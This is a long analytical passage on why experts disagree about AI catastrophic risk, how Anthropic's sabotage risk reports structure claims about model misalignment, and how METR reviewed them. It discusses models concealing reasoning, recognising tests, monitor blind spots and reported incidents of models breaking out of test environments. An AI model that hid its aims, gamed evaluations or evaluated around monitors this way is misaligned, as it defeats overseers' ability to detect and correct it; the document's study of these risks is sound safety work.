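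The evidence for this explanation is weaker because FRI inferred it from discussions about AI alone. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only on this subject, they may be making a special exception for a conclusion they already hold. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that anyone predicting a break with history has to build an argument for it, while someone predicting continuity can point to the record. Running the same exercise on an unrelated controversy would help distinguish the two possibilities.

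### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes a similar division. Some experts see AI as a *controllable tool*. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These views are clusters of correlated answers, so many people hold some beliefs from each. Of those surveyed, 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without its own goals, and 51% agreed that it would develop a drive for self-preservation. Respondents agreed more about what to do, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

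The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If so, teaching the concepts should raise concern. Field had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but FRI's sceptics had 80 hours and hardly changed their views. FRI chose them for their low estimates, so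 they are harder to persuade than most.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A small group of safety researchers may also have produced much of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, knew the vocabulary and were far less likely to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27 for academics. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23. If the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.2, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

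Sceptics could make the same argument in reverse, because the more concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Neither result shows which group's lack of knowledge matters more. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. I think unfamiliarity explains some of the low concern among ordinary AI researchers, but very little among the sceptics who have spent weeks on the subject.

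### The main positions at the end of 2026

Many of today's arguments are about how quickly AI will take over AI research, and what will happen then. People who expect this to happen quickly base their argument on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives them some evidence that the loop has begun.

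The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has recently moved towards this position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that AI was close to learning as people do, because companies were still training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned like a person could pick these up on the job. In November 2026, Patel said he had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

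The researcher Ege Erdil has longer timelines but still sees a substantial chance of very fast change. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had explained the reasons for longer timelines in an earlier discussion with Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed mainly about whether agency, the ability to act competently over time, is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil thought it was and expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil's 2040 date is much sooner, but it refers to full automation rather than economic transformation.

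In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

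AI's performance in mathematics is poor evidence for choosing between these positions, because a computer can check a proof. Better evidence would be AI choosing worthwhile research questions, or running a long project whose success nobody can score automatically. Slow institutions are more likely to delay the use of AI in hospitals and courts than inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research at once. Kapoor and colleagues' argument would therefore be weakest if most of the danger came from systems that a company had not yet released.

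A short timeline also does not imply a high risk. FRI's sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that very capable AI would arrive this century, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe were more than a hundred times lower.

### Selection, money and friends

People on each side often explain the other's views by its incentives. Those paid to work on AI safety have a reason to find the danger large, while those paid to build AI have a reason to find it manageable. But incentives are often mixed. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors believe its models are powerful, which may encourage dramatic warnings, and also gains if regulators believe the models are safe.

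Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody's judgment is biased. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. People who think AI is too dangerous to build may turn down jobs at AI companies or leave them, which makes the remaining staff less worried on average than the full group of people who have considered the question.

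The same dispute appeared in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One superforecaster argued that the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history, while the sceptics would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. Another participant replied that the institute had picked these sceptics for disagreeing, so their failure to change their minds was weaker evidence than if it had chosen superforecasters at random. Both points are fair, though superforecasters may have more to lose than the first commenter allowed, since their reputation depends on not getting carried away by dramatic stories.

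An incentive makes a person's opinion less informative, but it doesn't make the opposite opinion more likely to be true. Suppose an unbiased expert would call the risk high 90% of the time if it were high and 30% of the time if it were low. The expert's warning then triples the odds of high risk. If an incentive raises those figures to 95% and 80%, the warning multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, which makes it much weaker evidence of high risk, but still evidence.

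Social influence is harder to allow for. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk would rise to at least 5%, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable if their peers reached their conclusions separately. But if five colleagues each lower their estimates because the other four seem less worried, an outsider may count five pieces of evidence when there is at most one. Collecting private first estimates, as in the IDEA protocol, reduces this problem. An organiser can also ask people who later change their minds what they learned and from whom.

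## Writing the judgment down as a structured risk argument

A sceptical colleague can't easily challenge a risk rating such as "low" given without reasons. If the developer writes down its reasons and how each one supports the rating, the colleague can reject one and work out how much the rating should change. Engineers in other dangerous industries have set out their reasoning this way for decades, in documents called *safety cases*.

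### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Sub-claims support a main claim about safety, and evidence supports the sub-claims. At each level, the writer explains why the support is enough to establish the claim above it.

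Suppose a company claims that its model would give criminals no serious help with hacking. One sub-claim is that criminals would need the model to find new software flaws by itself, and another is that it can't. As evidence for the second, the company reports that the model failed all 40 test tasks. It reasons that a model with the ability would have passed some of them. A reader can accept every test result and still reject that reasoning, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor tools.

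Operators of British nuclear plants were among the first to write safety cases. Oil companies in the North Sea had to write them too after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that each operator show the regulator why its own platform was safe, instead of only complying with detailed rules. Safety cases have since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and the machine-learning systems in cars. AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a guide to structuring safety cases that March. The same year, the UK's AI institute began research on them, and Anthropic published sketches of arguments it might use for future models.

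### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's policy committed it to writing a full case about misalignment once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe a practice run at writing such a case, for Claude Opus 4. They assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible".

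The document is called a risk report because it estimates the existing level of risk and doesn't argue that the risk is below a level fixed in advance. Most safety cases in engineering have such a level, so a regulator can reject a case that fails to show the risk is below it. A regulator can't reject a risk report on those grounds if the report has no such level, though its estimate can still be wrong.

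The team was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. It didn't think these general points were enough, so it also examined the most important routes to harm one by one. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the work, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine routes.

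Researchers had usually planned to base such a case on one of three grounds: the model can't do serious harm, it has no harmful aims, or people would stop it. Bowman found that none of these was strong enough alone for today's models. Opus 4 could do some alarming things if nobody was watching, its aims were probably but not certainly benign, and the safeguards were incomplete. The team therefore had to combine partial reasons.

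The work led Anthropic to revise its account of the threats substantially and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. An internal team and METR reviewed the report, and both endorsed the rating while doubting some of the evidence and arguments. But the process was slow. Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August and was published on 28 October. The August 2026 report had a shorter delay, covering events up to 15 July and appearing on 14 August.

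Anthropic also argued that the pilot's conclusion would hold for later models within a defined scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Reusing an argument saves months, but it works only if the next model resembles the last. In April 2026, Anthropic gave less weight to continuity with earlier models when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large.

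| Report | Main model | Rating | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | General claims about goals and abilities, then nine routes to harm |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Four claims, then eight routes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Two assessments (would the model try, and would it succeed?), then six routes |
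| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Eight claims, then eight routes |

The rating barely changed across the first three reports, but the reasons for it did. In February, Anthropic based it partly on Opus 4.6's limited ability at long software tasks. In April, the company wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions on its list, so it could not rule any of them out on the grounds of limited access. The argument therefore relied more on the model's aims and on safeguards.

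### The eight claims of August 2026

The August report also covers automated research and biological weapons, but its argument about misalignment has the most explicit structure. That argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The risk is that a model with wide access inside an organisation deliberately, rather than by honest mistake, tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes severe harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

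Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, so a model can be misaligned in one conversation and not in the next. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the company's published principles for the model. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it appears in so few that testers could plausibly miss it. It is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and *severe* if it could contribute to one of the listed routes to harm.

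These are Anthropic's eight claims in simplified wording:

| | Claim | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Allows an absence of warning signs to count as evidence |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers misbehaviour that Anthropic has seen |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Covers the worst case |
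| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Covers rarer hidden problems |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Reduces the harm in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Reduces the harm in claim 3 |
| 7 | The account of the threats is sufficient | Covers routes to harm that are not on the list |
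| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers tampering by people or by other AI systems |

Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic has to argue that it does little catastrophic harm. Its main reason is that the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying to finish their assigned tasks. Unknown pervasive misalignment could do far more damage, and safeguards might miss it, so Anthropic relies mostly on arguing that it is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments and adds that current models would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe.

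Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if it did. Claim 1 concerns covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to undermine oversight without being detected, such as reasoning about a plan without revealing it in writing. Years of use without signs of scheming are good evidence that models aren't scheming if they lack these capabilities, but weak evidence if they have them. Thezvi, who reviewed each claim, thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is sceptical of some of the evidence, because a model that could hide its abilities might also recognise when it is being tested.

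Claim 5 includes an argument about harms that people could still reverse. A model would probably need several attempts to cause such harm, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic could then limit the damage. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether the monitor's misses are independent. If they are, and the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if it misses the first attempt because of a blind spot, it may miss the other nine for the same reason. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had such a blind spot.

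Claim 6 has a deeper problem because it concerns a scenario where pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, which means the company's detection methods have already failed. Thezvi rejects the claim for this reason, while granting that "somewhat likely" is a modest assertion. Anthropic could reply that some safeguards restrict what a model can do even if no one suspects it is misaligned, but those safeguards would have to justify the claim with little help from detection.

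On Claim 7, thezvi objects that having good answers to eight threats is little evidence of having one for a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic had built its safeguards without thinking about those threats, just as an exam is fair only if the students haven't practised its questions.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
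- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

All but the second describe ways a dangerous model could produce reassuring evidence. A flaw like that could weaken several of the claims at once.

### Why "very low" became "low"

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three of them two weeks before its report, and it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AISI case when it published the report. In July, OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident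 made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment arises only when someone trains a model to have it.

Anthropic still thought that its arguments "likely" supported "very low", and presented the higher rating as a response to increased uncertainty. This may sound like a gesture of caution, but uncertainty about an argument does raise the risk. Suppose the argument, if sound, implies a risk of 0.1%, and that the risk is 5% if the argument is wrong. With a 10% chance that it is wrong, the overall risk is

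0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

This is almost six times the figure that the argument supports on its own, even though the argument is probably right.

Thezvi found another difficulty in the report's own ratings. The total risk is a sum of parts that can't be negative, so it can't be smaller than any one of them. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates one part, the risk from engineered misalignment, as "low". If "low" means the same thing there as in the overall rating, the overall rating could not have been "very low". Anthropic may have meant the rating in Claim 8 as an upper limit, but then readers need to know which of its other ratings are upper limits too.

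Thezvi agrees that the risk is at least low and is inclined to call it medium. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right.

### Four reasons for "very unlikely"

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Experience with its earlier models and its alignment assessment (the tests and audits in which it looks for bad behaviour) each suggest that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models suggest that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to arise by accident, and an examination of how it trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 supports the same rating. None of the four supports "very unlikely" alone, but together they can if each adds evidence that the others don't.

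Multiplying the four ratings would be a mistake because each one already includes the reader's starting point. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, the product is about 0.5%. But someone who began at 50%, and reached each figure from one independent line of evidence, should end at about 1.8% after seeing all four. Someone who began at 20% would have learned nothing from a line of evidence that left them at 20%.

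A simpler approach is to state the starting point and ask how often a misaligned model would pass each test. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model is misaligned. A sound model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes a quarter of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned becomes

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 1) = 5.9%

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test is worthless, so that every model passes it. A misaligned model then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475, and the answer rises to 10.6%.

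With four such tests, the result depends heavily on whether they fail together:

| Assumption | After passing one test | After passing four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every test works | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Each test has its own 30% chance of being worthless | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| One flaw has a 30% chance of making every test worthless | 10.6% | 7.0% |

In the last row, as in the staff survey, adding more of the same kind of evidence doesn't help. A hundred more tests would leave the probability at 7.0%. It would help much more if the developer could show that the chance of a shared flaw was only 5% rather than 30%, because four tests would then bring the probability down to about 1.3%.

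Anthropic's four lines of evidence fall somewhere between the last two rows. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on Claim 1, because they assume that severe misalignment would have become apparent. Thezvi adds that a company that knows what it will measure tends to train its models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on those measurements. Anthropic's report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, who raised the same concern.

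The training experiments depend less on Claim 1, but their weakness is that the deliberately misaligned models were easy to spot. In April, Anthropic also noted that the research had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview. Examining the training process is the most independent of the four, because researchers can check whether a training task rewards bad behaviour without relying on what the model reveals. It can still miss a model that behaves well during training to hide its aims.

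If two of the four tests in the example share a flaw and the other two can each fail separately, the probability is 1.9%. Partial independence therefore gives most of the benefit of full independence, and "very unlikely" is a defensible summary of Anthropic's evidence. It would be much harder to defend if all four lines of evidence depended on models being unable to hide.

The same problem affected the April report. Anthropic assessed separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed, and described its sources of evidence as "often independent". But it used the tests of covert capabilities in both assessments, so a mistake in those tests would make both an attempt and its success look less likely.

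### The same words, a hundredfold apart

Anthropic defines misalignment precisely, but its terms for probability much less precisely. Thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and without them the final rating is partly intuitive. The summary tables of the February and April reports give the ratings in words, without numbers.

Anthropic gave an example of the size of harm it meant. In February, it prioritised actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 10%, an increase of half would bring it to 15%, adding five percentage points. A 1% chance of such an action would then add 0.05 points. Anthropic's "very low" rating is therefore not the probability of the catastrophe itself, and readers would need a figure for the background danger to infer anything about that probability from the rating.

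Other organisations publish a key to their words, though the keys differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities from 0% to 10%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Consider two readers who apply their own numbers to claims 3 and 6:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" that pervasive misalignment exists | 0.2% | 10% |
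| "Somewhat likely" that safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from it | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that it exists and safeguards would fail | 0.04% | 4% |

The results differ by a factor of 100, although both readers accept the two claims and both values for "very unlikely" fit the climate panel's key. In the earlier example, more safeguards were worth adding if the risk was above 2%, so only the second reader would add them. As reviewers, both could honestly write that Anthropic was right. Longer arguments widen the gap because the differences multiply, as they did with Carlsmith's steps.

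Even a rough range would help. If Anthropic had written that "very unlikely" meant 1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" meant 60% to 80%, the result would lie between 0.2% and 2%. That tenfold range is wide, but readers could see it and dispute it.

Such similar terms are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Two months later, the company deliberately changed "very low" to "low".

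### How confident to be in the whole argument

Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach numbers to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. They found it hard to justify a number for overall confidence, but concluded that producing estimates can improve the argument. Someone who has to choose between 70% and 95% for a sub-claim will often discover that the sub-claim is vague or that evidence is missing.

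The lowest-level claims in the argument rest directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in these claims by running a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. Outsiders can repeat such a panel and read its reasoning, but the models may share mistakes, as the simulated experts in the ransomware study seemed to.

The developer then has to combine the estimates. Suppose the top claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, because each has a 5% chance of being false and those chances add up to at most 25%. It can't be above 95%, the chance that any one of them is true.

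When a conclusion needs every sub-claim, it is safer for the sub-claims to share a cause of failure, because their failures then overlap instead of adding up. The opposite is true when several lines of evidence each support the same conclusion, as in Claim 3, because lines that fail together can't make up for one another. A diagram of boxes and arrows can look the same in both cases, so the writer has to specify which kind of argument it shows.

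Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to decide which *defeaters* to investigate first. A defeater is a reason an argument might fail, such as a model recognising that it is in a test. One simple way to rank them is to multiply the probability that each is real by the amount it would add to the risk. If there is a 10% chance that models can hide their reasoning, and this would add five percentage points to the risk, that defeater scores 0.5. A 40% chance that somebody graded a benchmark wrongly, which would add 0.1 points, scores 0.04. The developer should work on hidden reasoning first, even though the grading error is more likely and much easier to fix.

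The executives who approve a release will not read the whole 186-page August report, and Barrett and colleagues suggest ways to tell such people how confident to be. A single rating isn't enough. If many of the claims would fail along with Claim 1, the decision-maker should hear that in the same sentence as the word "low".

### When the structure hides weak evidence

A numbered argument looks rigorous even when its evidence is weak. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A competent safety case would probably have identified the hazard.

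Anthropic's reports list errors and limitations that it could have left out, so it has not treated them as paperwork. But its argument from earlier models, like the assumption about the Nimrod, takes a period without disaster as evidence that the next period will be similar. Anthropic's period is much shorter and covers systems that change every few months.

The format also encourages one-sided work. The writer starts from a claim that the system is safe and collects support for it, and nobody has the job of building an equally detailed case that it is dangerous. All eight of the August claims are reassuring. Thezvi considers the support for Claim 4 weak, mostly an appeal to Anthropic's experience. Reading the whole argument left thezvi slightly less confident that the risk was low, because thezvi had expected the company's best arguments to be stronger. That reaction is sensible, since the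 company had a strong incentive to find good arguments.

But because Anthropic had separated its claims, thezvi could also accept claims 1 and 3, reject claims 6 and 7, and point out the trouble with claim 8. An unstructured essay with the same weaknesses would have been harder to criticise. The structure does the most harm when readers count the claims instead of examining the weakest one.

Developers can make weak evidence easier to spot by stating in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic's April report includes a section on observations that could change its assessment. The August report is less specific in places. Anthropic wrote that it believed a defence should be possible against a model planting hidden flaws in code to help a later model, and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Thezvi asked for a commitment that specifies when the defence would be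 required and what it would involve.

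## Reviewing someone else's risk argument

Outsiders see only the parts of a risk report that the developer publishes, and few have time to check 186 pages, so they often rely on a reviewer who has seen more. METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment three times, in October 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. It agreed with the company's rating every time, but its opinion of the argument behind the rating got worse.

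### How METR grades an argument

In its review of the October 2025 pilot, METR split Anthropic's report into 16 claims: three overall conclusions, ten claims about routes to harm and three general claims about the model. It assessed them in three ways:

- *Adequacy of information*: whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled.
- *Analytical rigour*: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was more confident than it should have been.
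- *Agreement*: whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or from anywhere else.

METR also rated each flaw. A *minor* flaw is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A *significant* flaw creates real doubt about a particular claim but leaves the main conclusion standing. A *critical* flaw probably affects the main conclusion. The worst flaw sets the grade for information or rigour, which is "sufficient" if there are only minor flaws, "non-critical" if at least one is significant, and "critical" if at least one is critical. These are some of the grades from the pilot:

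| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Sufficient | Non-critical | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Sufficient | Non-critical | Mostly agree |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Non-critical | Sufficient | Agree |
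| Its overall contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |

METR found nine minor flaws, three significant ones and no critical ones. One minor flaw was that Anthropic had taken the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks. METR thought the two were almost unrelated, but Anthropic had better evidence for the same claim, so the mistake made little difference.

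METR's most important objection was about hidden motives, and it weakened two of the three general claims. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly be concealing any, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that concealment might need no planning, because training could teach a model not to mention certain things and to recognise a test without saying so.

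A reviewer can judge how serious a flaw is only by knowing how much of the conclusion depends on the flawed part of the argument. METR complained that Anthropic often didn't make this clear, and asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed its conclusion if that evidence had come out differently.

METR also tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on unpublished evidence. It had read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability and that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be.

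Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the draft could not have found this.

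METR wanted to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers can see only the questions.

### Why agreement gets its own column

Reviewers can believe a conclusion for reasons the developer never gave. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and months of public use. A single overall grade would have misled readers, because a good one would have given Anthropic credit for evidence it hadn't produced and a bad one would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

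Reviewers' reasons for agreeing also determine how long they will agree. Suppose two reviewers both put the risk from a model at 0.1%, but for different reasons. Each row below assumes that the rows above it are true.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has dangerous hidden aims | 10% | 0.4% |
| Chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 2% | 50% |
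| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if a later model raises the second figure to 80% | 4% | 0.16% |

Both reviewers would write "agree" in a review of the current model. A year later, if the model were more capable and nothing else had changed, one would be 25 times as worried as the other. The first reviewer's position is close to the one METR reached in October 2026.

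### From "mostly adequate" to "far from adequate"

In the pilot review, METR called Anthropic's analysis "mostly adequate" to support its main conclusion. METR suspected that the tests might miss misalignment in a model that knew it was being tested, but it worried less about this because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

By March 2026, the same suspicion had become METR's main disagreement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, again accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but METR now considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR's confidence depended partly on the model's weeks of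 public use without a major incident.

The October 2026 review, which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote for METR, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

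Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is compatible with a low risk rating, because a misaligned model that can't do much is not very dangerous. But Anthropic's argument about the worst case relied mostly on hidden, pervasive misalignment being "very unlikely". They were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

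The three reviews covered different models, and METR had different access each time, so the change in tone doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic's arguments got worse, and they may not have gotten worse at all. The same quality of evidence is less reassuring about a more capable model, and METR has had fewer reasons to set aside its doubts over time. The early models were too weak to do much harm, and Opus 4.6 had a clean public record. By October 2026, Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, which left limited capability as the main reason for reassurance, and developers are working hard to make models more capable.

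METR commented on drafts of the pilot report, and Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant flaws, about twice as many as the published version. The fixes improved the report, but the published grades therefore describe Anthropic's work after outside help. For Opus 4.6, by contrast, METR published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the revision of 3 March, and recommended that readers use the first review. That review is a better guide to how well Anthropic assesses risk without METR's help.

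### Redactions and vetoes

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied considerably:

| Work | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
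| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Study of research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto can matter even if nobody has ever seen the developer use it. If one review in five is damning and a company blocks half of the damning ones, only one published review in nine will be damning, and readers will have no way of knowing about the blocked ones. A reviewer who expects a veto may also soften the wording to avoid one. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the October text, which is plausible given the phrase "far from adequate". A reviewer could better protect readers by announcing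 each review before starting it, so that readers would notice if one never appeared.

Redactions are easier to handle because a reviewer can describe what is missing. For the pilot, METR asked four questions about Anthropic's cuts to its report: what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the cuts reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about both to the public version, but METR couldn't independently verify the computing estimates.

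The terms of the November study allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible for data on how a company does its research.

Reviewers who need to be invited back have an obvious reason not to contest small things, which can weaken their reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in the report that its working relationships with the companies had affected the process, and that it had set a high bar for challenging redactions.

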